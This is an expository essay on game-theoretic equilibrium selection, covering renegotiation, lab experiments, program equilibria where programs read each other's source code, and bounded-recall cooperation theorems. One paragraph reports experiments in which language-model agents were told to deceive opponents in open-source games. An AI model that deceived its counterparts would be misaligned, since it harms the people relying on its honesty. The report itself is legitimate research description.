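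Farrell and Maskin exclude that with a stronger condition. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. In the coordination game, only 2, 2 meets this condition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for δ close to 1, the payoffs that meet it are exactly the Pareto-efficient ones above the minmax. This rules out permanent defection and 0.1 each, but still allows the lopsided cycle and arrangements that leave one player with almost nothing. The condition limits exploitation somewhat more in other games. When two firms that compete by choosing quantities collude on the monopoly profit, each must get more than a quarter of it.

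Farrell and Maskin report that when firms compete on price, no equilibrium passes this stricter test at discount factors close to 1. Even the weak test can remove good outcomes along with bad ones. In a version of stone-paper-scissors where the winner gets 1 and a tie gives both players nothing, taking turns to win would give each player an average of 1/2, but only the one-shot equilibrium payoff of 1/3 each passes. Such games are exceptional, since for almost all payoffs some efficient equilibrium passes the weak test when players are patient. Bernheim and Ray strengthened the condition in another way and, according to Farrell and Maskin, found that only cyclic behaviour meets their version in the Prisoner's Dilemma at some intermediate discount factors. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that either of their own tests suits games with more than two players, where a smaller group might renegotiate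 on its own, as the pair in the hot room would.

### What happens to a player who proposes something better?

Both tests assume that players will move to a better equilibrium whenever one is available. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, model the negotiation and find that they may not. After each round, there is some chance that one player gets to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or rejects. Because a proposal is a move in the game, the players' strategies can punish it. They compare such a proposal to a bribe that would benefit both parties, which a community can deter by rewarding whoever refuses and exposes it.

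Suppose an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 0.1, and Player 1 considers proposing full cooperation. The strategies can specify that if Player 2 refuses, play moves to a path worth 0.05 to Player 1 and 2.65 to Player 2. Player 2 would then refuse, because 2.65 is more than the 2 from cooperating. Player 1 would get 0.05 instead of 0.1, and so never makes the proposal. A more generous offer wouldn't help. The pair (0.05, 2.65) is efficient, so any plan that gives Player 1 more than 0.05 gives Player 2 less than 2.65, and Player 2 would refuse it too.

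Safronov and Strulovici identify which payoffs remain possible when patient players have frequent chances to make proposals. Each player must get at least their minmax payoff, and at least what they would get at the feasible outcome that is best for the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome that is best for the other player pays −1, which is below the minmax of 0, so the second requirement rules out none of the folk-theorem payoffs. In the coordination game, the best outcome for both players pays 2 each, and no other payoffs remain possible because a player who refuses an offer of 2 each cannot be rewarded with anything better.

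Letting players renegotiate removes the bad outcomes where their interests coincide, but can leave them in place where interests conflict. *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) similarly finds that norms can remain inefficient however often people may challenge them, and that the degree of inefficiency depends on how much conflict there is. Real groups may not reward the refusal of good offers as precisely as these equilibria require, but the tests that exclude bad outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma depend on an assumption about negotiation that does not follow from patience and rationality.

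### Focal points and communication

A simpler argument is that good equilibria stand out. Thomas Schelling called an option a focal point if people expect one another to choose it because it is conspicuous. In the coordination game, A stands out because it is both efficient and risk dominant. Thirty degrees stands out in a similar way. This is a good reason to expect strangers to start at 30, but a weaker reason to expect people to move there after a year at 99, because by then everyone expects 99.

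Letting the players announce before play that they will choose A does not remove any equilibrium of the original game if the messages are free and non-binding. Ignoring the messages is also an equilibrium, because if one player ignores announcements, the other has no reason to act on them either. Safronov and Strulovici therefore have to assume that an accepted proposal takes effect.

People do seem to use such messages. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* cites an experiment by Charness (2000) on stag hunt games, in which the efficient choice is risky because the partner may not make it too. Participants settled on the efficient outcome when one of them could send a message first. This suggests that communication can help players avoid bad outcomes in games with little conflict, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

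### Would anyone end up there?

Many readers of Taylor's example object that no group would coordinate on 99 degrees, since it would be strange for a hundred people who all prefer 30 to announce a rule that penalises cooling the room. *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* concedes that how such strategies could arise is a good question, and that game theory alone doesn't answer it.

The objection is right about where people would start, but equilibrium concerns whether people who already expect 99 would each keep to it. One commenter on the post imagines a room that was once freezing, so setting the dial high helped everyone and it made sense to punish anyone who turned it down. Conditions then changed slowly, and people who could not discuss the rule kept enforcing it. Nobody in this story chose a hot room. Each person only has to believe that the others will punish a deviation,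 and nobody tests that belief because anyone who did so alone would expect to end up worse off.

As long as nobody deviates from such a norm, a person who would secretly refuse to punish does exactly as well as one who would take part. The willingness to punish could therefore fade unnoticed, and then a person would benefit from turning down the dial. Occasional slips counteract this, because they bring on rounds at 100, and anyone who refuses to join in those rounds prolongs them.

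Another commenter simulated the game with agents that chose among four rules: always 30, always 100, the 99-degree norm, or a random setting. The agents occasionally switched rules, favouring those that had given better results. In all ten runs, every agent was at 30 within 10,000 steps. The agents began with random rules, so this supports the claim that a group would not arrive at the norm, but it provides little evidence about whether a group already following the norm would escape it.

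### What people do in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, and the participants know it. For *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette recruited 266 New York University undergraduates for 18 sessions. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, anonymously and by computer, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. In each round, a lone defector earned 50 points and the cooperating partner earned 12, while two defectors earned 25 each. The payoff for mutual cooperation and the continuation probability varied between sessions. The table shows the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all the repeated games.

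| Payoff for mutual cooperation | δ = 1/2 | δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 39% | 85% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in every cell except the top left. Yet in two of those five cells, about a quarter of the students or fewer cooperated. Practice didn't reliably help. Of the 15 sessions in which an equilibrium supported cooperation, cooperation fell between the first and last repeated games in eight and rose in seven. Mutual cooperation also passes most versions of the renegotiation test in all five cells. The students could not talk to each other, so this is not evidence about actual renegotiation, but passing the test is a poor predictor of what people do when they can't renegotiate.

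Dal Bó and Fréchette later pooled data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round where an equilibrium supported cooperation, compared with 14% where none did. By the fifteenth, the figures were 53% and 17%. Where cooperation was also risk dominant, it reached 63% by the fifteenth game. Cooperation varied widely between treatments, reaching very high levels in some and staying close to zero in others.

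Their estimates also cover the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, which is the same as one of their cases after rescaling the payoffs. For players who have already played fourteen repeated games, the predicted rate of first-round cooperation is about 50% at δ = 0.5 and 81% at δ = 0.895. Full cooperation is an equilibrium at both values of δ.

Much of the variation seems to come from uncertainty about the partner. If the partner plays Grim with probability q and otherwise always defects, playing Grim is at least as good as always defecting when q is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). This threshold is 50% at δ = 0.5 but only about 6% at δ = 0.895. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation rises as the threshold falls, especially where cooperation is risk dominant. Their estimate still implies that about a fifth of experienced players would defect in the first round of a game with a 6% threshold.

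The bad equilibrium that appears in these experiments is the simplest one, in which players always defect. The experiments give no sign that people fall into elaborate arrangements like the one-in-twenty schedule. When *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* estimated which of six strategies the experienced students were using, always defecting and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80% of the data.

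## What happens when players can read each other's source code?

In a repeated game, players can respond only to what the others have already done. If they could see how the others make decisions, they could respond before anyone acts, even in a game played only once. Theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that takes the other players' source code as input and outputs an action.

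When programs can read each other's source code, each program's action can depend on how the other decides. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* contrasts open-source games with simultaneous choice, where neither player knows the other's action, and with sequential choice, where one player sees the other's action first. Submitting programs without access to each other's code changes little. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a program that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates, which has the same effect as simply cooperating.

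A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so no player can gain by being the only one to submit a different program. Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein, in his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), studied games between programs that read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all proposed the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which later writers call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two players who submit CliqueBot get 2 each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 0, because CliqueBot defects.

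### A folk theorem for a single round

Tennenholtz showed that the same idea works in every game. In the version of the result given in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a list of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it gives each player at least their minmax payoff and the players can produce it by randomising independently. The theorem restricts which programs the players may submit, to avoid programs that run forever.

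For two players the proof is short. Let s₁ and s₂ be randomised actions that together give the target payoffs v₁ and v₂. Both players submit the same text, which contains instructions for each role:

1. Compare the other program's text with this program's own text.
2. If the two are identical, play s₁ when acting for Player 1 and s₂ when acting for Player 2.
3. If they differ, play the action that holds the other player to their minmax payoff.

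A program can carry out step 1 without circularity because it can contain instructions for reconstructing its own text. If both players submit the program, they get v₁ and v₂. If Player 1 submits anything else, Player 2's program punishes Player 1, who then gets at most m₁, which is no more than v₁. The same holds for Player 2, so the programs are in equilibrium.

Conversely, no other payoffs are possible in equilibrium. The two programs randomise separately, so players can achieve the resulting payoffs without a shared coin toss. A player who expected less than the minmax payoff could instead submit a program that ignores its input and plays the randomised action that guarantees it.

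The proof doesn't require players to be patient. In a repeated game, a deviator gains something before the punishment starts, but here the punishment comes in the same round as the deviation. This is also why players can achieve payoffs exactly equal to the minmax. The threat works whether or not the punishers would want to carry it out. In the peace-and-attack game, a player wouldn't want to attack after the other deviates, but their program attacks whenever the texts differ.

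In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If Player 1 cooperates with probability p and Player 2 with probability q, their average payoffs are 3q − p and 3p − q. As p and q vary between 0 and 1, these pairs cover the whole set of feasible payoffs, so programs can achieve every payoff pair that patient players can achieve in the repeated game. The same is true in the coordination game, where programs can give both players the same payoff, at any value from 2/3 to 2.

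In other games, independent randomising is more restrictive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) includes a game in which two players try to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 pays 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, slot 2 pays 1 and 3, and slot 3 pays both players 1. If they choose different slots, both get 0. With a shared coin toss, they could pick between slots 1 and 2 and average 2 each. If they randomise separately, they sometimes choose different slots, and the highest equal average payoff they can get is 1.

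*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, extends the result for two players to all feasible, individually rational payoffs, including those that require a shared coin toss. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain that Tennenholtz's programs can randomise while they run, whereas in the 2010 model the players randomise when they choose their programs, which then run deterministically.

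Randomising at that stage lets the players create a shared coin toss. In the meeting game, each player can write a randomly chosen 0 or 1 into their program. The programs read both digits and pick slot 1 if the digits match and slot 2 if they don't. Neither player can bias the result as long as the other's digit is random, so each gets 2 on average. If a player submits some other kind of program, the opponent's program picks the slot the opponent prefers, and the deviator gets at most 1.

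### Bad program equilibria

The theorem limits payoffs only by feasibility and the minmax, so it allows the same bad outcomes as the folk theorem for repeated games. In the coordination game, suppose both players submit a program that compares the two programs' texts. If the texts match, the program plays A when it runs for Player 1, and when it runs for Player 2 it plays A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise. If the texts differ, it plays A with probability 1/3.

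Each player then averages 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 they would each get if both played B. Always playing A would give both players 2. But if Player 2 made that one change, the program's text would be different, so Player 1's program would punish it and Player 2 would get 2/3. Sustaining 0.8 in the repeated game required a discount factor of at least 15/16, but here it requires no patience.

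The bad arrangements in the Prisoner's Dilemma carry over in the same way. Two matching programs that each cooperate with probability 1/20 give both players 0.1. If Player 1's program cooperates half the time and Player 2's always does, Player 1 averages 2.5 and Player 2 averages 0.5, as in the lopsided cycle of the repeated game.

Letting programs read each other's source code can add equilibria, but it can't remove the original game's pure Nash equilibria, even the bad ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that each of them survives as a pair of programs that ignore their input, however much of the code programs can see. Suppose both players choosing B is an equilibrium of the original game. If the other player's program always plays B, your program can't change that, and B is still a best reply. Two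 programs that always play B are therefore in equilibrium, as are two programs that always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Programs that look for proofs

CliqueBot is fragile in practice because if one player adds a space to the text, both programs defect. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different version, and both programs again defect. Two players who want to cooperate with CliqueBot must therefore agree on the exact text in advance.

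To avoid this, a program has to examine what the other program does instead of how it is written, which is hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Bárász and colleagues proposed a solution in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A reliable proof system proves only true statements, so FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects. An opponent can therefore get at most 2, by cooperating, so two FairBots are in equilibrium if they cooperate with each other.

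Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other needs the same kind of proof, so it looks as if neither search could get started. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% guessed that they would defect.

In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It states that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Critch and colleagues outline the argument for programs like FairBot roughly as follows:

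1. Construct a sentence S that states: "If S is provable, both programs will cooperate." Logic allows sentences to refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose S is provable. The programs could then prove S, and could also prove that S is provable by checking the proof. Together these yield a proof that both programs will cooperate.
3. A program that finds such a proof cooperates. So if S is provable, both programs will cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so the reasoning up to this point is a proof of S.
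4. Since S is now provable, both programs will cooperate. The programs can find this proof, and so they do.

Bárász and colleagues gave their programs unlimited time. Critch later proved a version of their result for programs that search only for proofs up to k characters long, provided k is large enough. Checking every text up to that length would take far too long, but the order of the search doesn't affect the result. Critch and colleagues note that the programs can stop almost immediately if they try the right proof first.

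The same logic can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues call the length-limited FairBot DUPOC, because it defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. They also consider CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other, although CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other will, so defection becomes a self-fulfilling prediction.

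However, this pair of CUPODs is not an equilibrium. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another valid proof, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one defecting. A player whose CUPOD faces another CUPOD could therefore switch to DUPOC and get 3 instead of 0.

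### Programs that run each other

It may be impossible to prove things about a large neural network, but one can still run it and see what it does. If two programs simulate each other, however, each simulation starts another, and the process never ends. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) solves this problem with randomness. With a small probability ε, its program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

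When two such programs meet, every simulation has probability ε of being the last. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the action of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose a player submits a program that defects with probability q. The opponent notices this in its simulation and defects with probability (1 − ε)q. The player's average payoff is then

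3(1 − (1 − ε)q) − (1 − q) = 2 − (2 − 3ε)q.

A player gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is at most 2/3. This is the same condition that makes tit-for-tat a Nash equilibrium in the repeated game, δ ≥ 1/3, with 1 − ε in place of the discount factor δ. Each simulation acts as an earlier round, and the program copies what its opponent did in that round.

Oesterheld's program has access to only one earlier step, so it can't follow strategies that depend on a longer history. With three or more players, it may also never finish running, because a program that simulates two others starts about two new simulations, and each of those starts two more.

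Cooper and colleagues designed a program that avoids both limitations. It uses a sequence of random numbers to determine how many earlier rounds to simulate. It then simulates all the programs in those rounds, giving them shortened versions of the sequence so that they act as if they were at an earlier point in the game. It chooses its action in response to the whole simulated history.

Whether these programs share the random numbers determines how much of Tennenholtz's payoff set they can reach. If they share them, they can reach every feasible list of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the minmax, including lists that require a shared coin toss, which Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover. The result leaves out lists that give any player exactly the minmax.

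If each program has its own random numbers, simulation can't reach the whole set. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead try to run off with 14 or hire a lawyer. Two lawyers can force an equal split that leaves everyone with 9. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain full cooperation, because each pirate's minmax payoff is at most 9.

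Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, based on a part of its random sequence that stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. In a quarter of cases, an opponent's simulations show only cooperation, however many rounds it simulates. The two opponents run their simulations separately, so one may see a defection when the other doesn't, and they can't coordinate a punishment. The defector averages at least 10.66 whatever punishment they use, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. Cooper and colleagues show that no simulation-based approach can reach all of Tennenholtz's payoffs without shared randomness, but they leave open exactly which ones it can reach.

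The difficulty disappears when each player's action changes everyone's payoff by fixed amounts, regardless of what the others do. In such games, independent simulation can reach every payoff list in Tennenholtz's set that is strictly above the minmax. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one of these games, since cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

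### Does robustness remove the bad equilibria?

Programs that always defect or always play B don't depend on matching text, so no program is more robust. Cooper and colleagues' results apply to bad payoffs as well as good ones. Simulating programs can sustain a payoff of 0.1 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma without shared randomness, and 0.8 each in the coordination game with shared randomness.

Glass notes that a rule such as "share if and only if they would share with me" doesn't determine what two players who follow it will do. They satisfy the rule if they both share, and also if they both refuse. Two copies of Oesterheld's program cooperate because the program cooperates when it stops simulating. If it defected at that point instead, they would always defect.

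A single player could escape that trap. Someone who switched to always cooperating would get 3(1 − ε) − 1 = 2 − 3ε, because the other program would copy the cooperation most of the time. But players can write programs that punish such attempts. Suppose a program in the coordination game plays B with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent. The program then plays B if the simulated opponent plays B, but plays A with only probability 1/3 if the simulated opponent plays A.

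When two of these programs play each other, both always play B and get 1 each. A player who switches to always playing A gets less than 2/3, and mixing A and B doesn't raise the payoff above 1 either. Unlike CliqueBot's equilibrium, this one survives changes to a program's text that leave its behaviour the same, but it is still a bad equilibrium.

Language models offer another way to read code, which several recent experiments have tested. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even when the code had scrambled names and no comments. They also had the model Kimi K2 write and revise programs after seeing its opponent's previous code, and found that agents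 told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini rewrite each player's program in response to the other's. It quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games, but its results were unstable in a more complex food-gathering task. Their method keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff, so the results reveal little about which outcome players with conflicting interests would reach. In Glass's experiment, the strategies were short documents in plain English, and a language model decided whether each would share with or take from each of the others. Out of nine strategies, the one that shared only with those who would share with it scored highest. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last, though this ranking depends on which strategies were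 in the tournament.

### Is seeing the history the same as seeing the code?

The two folk theorems are so similar that one might regard a full history and full source code as the same kind of information. A simple argument for this is that if you know a player's strategy, you only need the history to work out what they will do in the current round. For example, someone who knows that their partner follows Grim only has to check whether anyone has defected. In an equilibrium, players have correct expectations about each other's strategies, so the history is the only other information they need.

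But the history doesn't reveal a player's strategy, since grim, tit-for-tat and always cooperating can all produce the same unbroken run of cooperation. It also doesn't show what the player would do against a different opponent. The source code specifies both, and players can read it before the first round.

When a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has a known last round, players who see only the history can't sustain cooperation. Two programs that check each other's text at the start can cooperate to the end, because a program written to defect in the last round would have a different text and would face defection in every round. Programs can also check each other's text in a game played only once, where there is no history to see.

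However, players may have the code and still be unable to understand it. No general method can determine what every possible program will do, and some true statements about programs have no proof in a given system. Even simple facts can be impossible to establish if time is short. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CUPOD that can search only for proofs of up to ten characters. It can't prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets exploited, even though a single round of history would have been more informative than the code.

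Cooper and colleagues prove a precise link between repeated games and games played by programs that simulate each other, although program games and repeated games are not equivalent in general. If all players but one use the paper's program with shared randomness, everyone's expected payoff equals the average payoff in a corresponding repeated game with discount factor 1 − ε. In that repeated game, players see a common random signal each round and can hide actions based on private randomness. The programs construct the history they respond to, so a single round of play can have the strategic structure of a long repeated game.

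Abram Demski had earlier suggested something similar in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). An agent that tries to predict a decision can look at similar but simpler problems, including the same game played by agents who have had less time to think. Demski describes the agent as coming later in "logical time" than those examples, just as a chess player's move comes after the games the player has imagined. Such agents can play tit-for-tat in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski offers this as an informal picture, not a theory, and points out that it shares a problem with the folk theorem, since if every game is in effect a repeated game, very bad outcomes are hard to rule out in every game.

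### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to limit the damage without first agreeing on an equilibrium. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to everyone's strategies that leaves no player worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done, and sometimes leaves someone better off. For example, two countries that would go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war.

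DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to program games. They assume only that each player submits the best program given their own beliefs, which may be wrong, so the players need not be in a Nash equilibrium. In the meeting game, each player might expect the other to give way and so submit a program that always picks their own favourite slot. Player 1's program then picks slot 1, Player 2's picks slot 2, and both get 0.

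To avoid this, players can add a renegotiation step to their programs. If both programs have one, they compute what would happen by default. Each then specifies a set of outcomes that its own player would accept and that are at least as good as the default for both players. If the two sets overlap, the programs use a fixed rule to choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. If they don't, the programs keep the default.

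The players still have to decide what to accept, and each may hold out for a better deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player is willing to accept enough to guarantee every player at least their own lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the meeting game this is 1 each, which they can get by meeting in slot 3. Player 1 loses nothing by accepting slot 3 when the alternative is 0, as long as Player 1's program accepts it only against opponents who won't agree to slot 1. But if Player 1 also accepted outcomes that gave Player 2 more than 1, Player 2 would have a reason to stop accepting slot 1.

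The guarantee matches the lower limit that Safronov and Strulovici found for renegotiation in repeated games. Both ensure each player a payoff of 2 in the coordination game but add nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be raised in general, because players with conflicting interests may do no better even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

The proof requires that players can use something like a shared coin toss, and that the rule for choosing among acceptable outcomes leaves nobody worse off when the programs add outcomes that are better for everyone. Players who are indifferent about accepting an additional outcome must accept it. Most importantly, players must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for accepting the extra outcomes that the guarantee requires.

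DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such punishment would be implausible, since a program that is willing to renegotiate treats unwilling programs exactly as it would if it were unwilling too. But the program that held both players to 0.8 in the coordination game punishes every change to the text, including an added offer to renegotiate, so a player who expects to face it has a good reason not to make the offer.

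## Can forgetting the distant past force players to cooperate?

Bad equilibria survive full information because players, or their programs, can punish anyone who tries to leave them. Aumann and Sorin proved that such equilibria disappear from the coordination game, and every other two-player common-interest game, if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other mechanically follows a fixed rule that looks back only a limited number of rounds. The rational players themselves remember everything. If the game is long enough, every equilibrium in which they don't randomise gives both players close to their best payoff.

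### An eight-by-eight table

The first hint that forgetting might force cooperation came in 1978, when Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with Jonathan Cave's help, studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can respond only to the other's last action. Each player then has eight strategies, so an eight-by-eight table describes the whole game. A strategy is weakly dominated if another does at least as well against every opposing strategy and better against at least one. When Aumann and Kurz repeatedly deleted weakly dominated strategies, only tit-for-tat remained.

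With the payoffs used here, and players who care only about long-run averages, the deletion takes four steps:

1. Tit-for-tat eliminates the version of itself that opens with defection. Of the two contrarian strategies, which do the opposite of the partner's last move, the one that opens with defection eliminates the other.
2. Tit-for-tat eliminates unconditional cooperation. This wasn't possible in step 1, because a tit-for-tat player who opens with defection gives 2 to an unconditional cooperator and only 1 to another tit-for-tat player.
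3. Tit-for-tat eliminates the remaining contrarian strategy.
4. Only tit-for-tat and permanent defection are left. Both get 0 against a defector, but against tit-for-tat the first gets 2 and the second gets 0, so permanent defection goes too.

Aumann and Sorin call this result purely computational because nobody could explain it. Unlike their theorem, the result also restricts the players' own memory.

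### A small chance of facing tit-for-tat

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) changes what one player believes, without restricting either player's memory. The game has a known last round, so two players who are certain of each other's rationality defect throughout. Suppose instead that Player 2 thinks there is a 1% chance that Player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. A similar doubt about Grim was enough to create one cooperative equilibrium, but Kreps and colleagues prove a result about all sequential equilibria. These are equilibria in which every choice is optimal given the player's current beliefs, which the player updates by the rules of probability wherever possible.

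The argument has four steps, given here with the payoffs of the running example.

1. If Player 1 ever departs from tit-for-tat, both players know that Player 1 is rational. Cooperation then unravels from the last round, and both defect from the next round on. So departing gives Player 1 at most 3 in total.
2. Until that happens, Player 2 believes there is at least a 1% chance of facing tit-for-tat. With n rounds left, Player 2 could cooperate until Player 1 defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. This is worth at least 0.02n − 1, or slightly less if Player 2 defected in the previous round.
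3. A tit-for-tat player's total never falls more than 4 behind the partner's, because a partner who exploits tit-for-tat a second time must first let it get even. So Player 1 can secure almost as much as Player 2 by sticking to tit-for-tat, at least 0.02(n − 2) − 7.
4. This is more than 3 when more than 502 rounds remain. Until then, a rational Player 1 plays exactly as tit-for-tat would.

Player 2 learns nothing from watching this, but has little reason to defect against someone who will respond as tit-for-tat would. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length. For this example, their formula gives a limit of about 1,600 rounds, less than 2% of a 100,000-round game. They note that their bounds are loose.

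Cooperation can survive even when Player 2 knows that Player 1 is rational, as long as Player 1 isn't sure that Player 2 knows. Player 1 then keeps pretending not to be rational, and Player 2 pretends to believe it because both benefit. Cooperation unravels from the start only if Player 1's rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

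The guarantee depends on tit-for-tat being the rule Player 2 has in mind. In a second model, each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation too much to want to exploit it. Kreps and colleagues find that this model has an equilibrium with long cooperation, but also equilibria without it. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, show that suitable uncertainty about single-round payoffs can replace any fixed rule, so the difference in results comes from the players' specific doubts, not from whether those doubts concern rules or payoffs.

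Fudenberg and Maskin can support bad outcomes as well as good ones because they are free to choose the players' doubts. For example, the lopsided cycle gives Player 2 an average of only about 0.5 per round. Suppose each player has a 1% chance of being a fixed type that keeps to its part of the cycle and defects forever after any departure. With 1,000 rounds left, the 1% chance of collecting that average to the end is worth about 5. This is enough to offset the 3 that a defection could gain and the 2 that Player 2 could lose if Player 1 turns out to be rational and defects first. So there is an equilibrium in which rational players keep to the cycle until fewer than about 1,000 rounds remain.

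Aumann and Sorin object that tit-for-tat appears in the 1982 theorem's assumptions as well as its conclusion. They wanted to derive cooperation from a broad class of possible rules, without selecting those rules for being cooperative.

### The theorem

The class is defined by recall. A fixed rule has recall ℓ if its action depends only on the other player's last ℓ moves. A rule with recall 0 plays the same action in every round. A rule with recall 1 can copy the other player's last move. A rule with recall 100 can be very complicated, but it can't react to anything that happened more than 100 rounds ago.

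Let z be the best pair of payoffs in a two-player common-interest game. Let ℓ be any fixed maximum recall, and suppose a probability distribution over rules with at most that recall gives positive probability to every rule with recall 0. Before play begins, each player is independently replaced with probability ε by a rule drawn from this distribution, and the other player isn't told. The game either lasts a known number of rounds or goes on forever with discounting.

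Aumann and Sorin prove that if ε is small enough and the game is long enough (or δ is close enough to 1), a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium exists, and every such equilibrium has payoffs close to z. The theorem doesn't require subgame perfection. It also holds if the discount factor changes from round to round.

Unlike the folk theorem, this is a guarantee, though only for pure equilibria. (Matsui, also in 1989, derived a similar guarantee from a small chance that one player's strategy leaks to the other.)

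### Why the players can't stay stuck at B

Suppose both rational players in the coordination game always choose B and get 1 each. Let ε be 1%, and let the only fixed rules be "always A" and "always B", with equal weight.

Player 1 tries playing A in every round. Player 2 expected B from both a rational partner and the always-B rule, so after the first A, Player 2 concludes that Player 1 is the always-A rule, to which the best reply is A. Such a partner turns up with a probability of only 0.5%, but continuing to play B against it would give up 2 per round, so any equilibrium strategy for Player 2 must switch to A. A rational Player 1 can then gain by imitating the rule, getting 0 in the first round and 2 in almost every later one instead of 1 throughout, so being stuck at B is not an equilibrium.

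With longer recall, one surprising move no longer reveals Player 1's rule, which might be, for example, to play A after seeing B and B after seeing A. Player 2 has to experiment. Because Player 1 recalls only the last ℓ rounds, Player 2 can learn the rule by trying every sequence of ℓ moves and recording the response to each. With two actions this takes at most ℓ2^ℓ + 1 rounds, which is 3 rounds for recall 1 and 10,241 for recall 10. After that, Player 2 can predict Player 1's moves perfectly and play the best reply to the rule. No experiment does lasting harm, because Player 1 forgets it after ℓ rounds. The total payoff Player 2 loses by exploring is therefore at most a constant C that doesn't depend on how long the game lasts.

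Player 2 may not explore in this way, but an equilibrium strategy has to do at least as well as exploring would. After a surprise, it therefore falls short of the best reply by at most C on average over the rules that Player 1 might be following. Since the shortfall against any single rule can't be negative, the shortfall against "always A" is at most C/μ, where μ is the probability of "always A" among the fixed rules.

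For recall 1 in the coordination game, the constants in Aumann and Sorin's proof give C = 16. If "always A" makes up a tenth of the fixed rules, Player 2 can lose at most 160 against it, plus at most 2 in the surprise round, or about 0.016 per round over 10,000 rounds. By always playing A, Player 1 therefore gets about 1.98 per round from a rational partner, or 1.96 after allowing for a 1% chance that the partner is a fixed rule that never cooperates, so no equilibrium can give Player 1 less than about 1.96. Since the players' payoffs are identical, a rational Player 2 can't get less than about 1.94.

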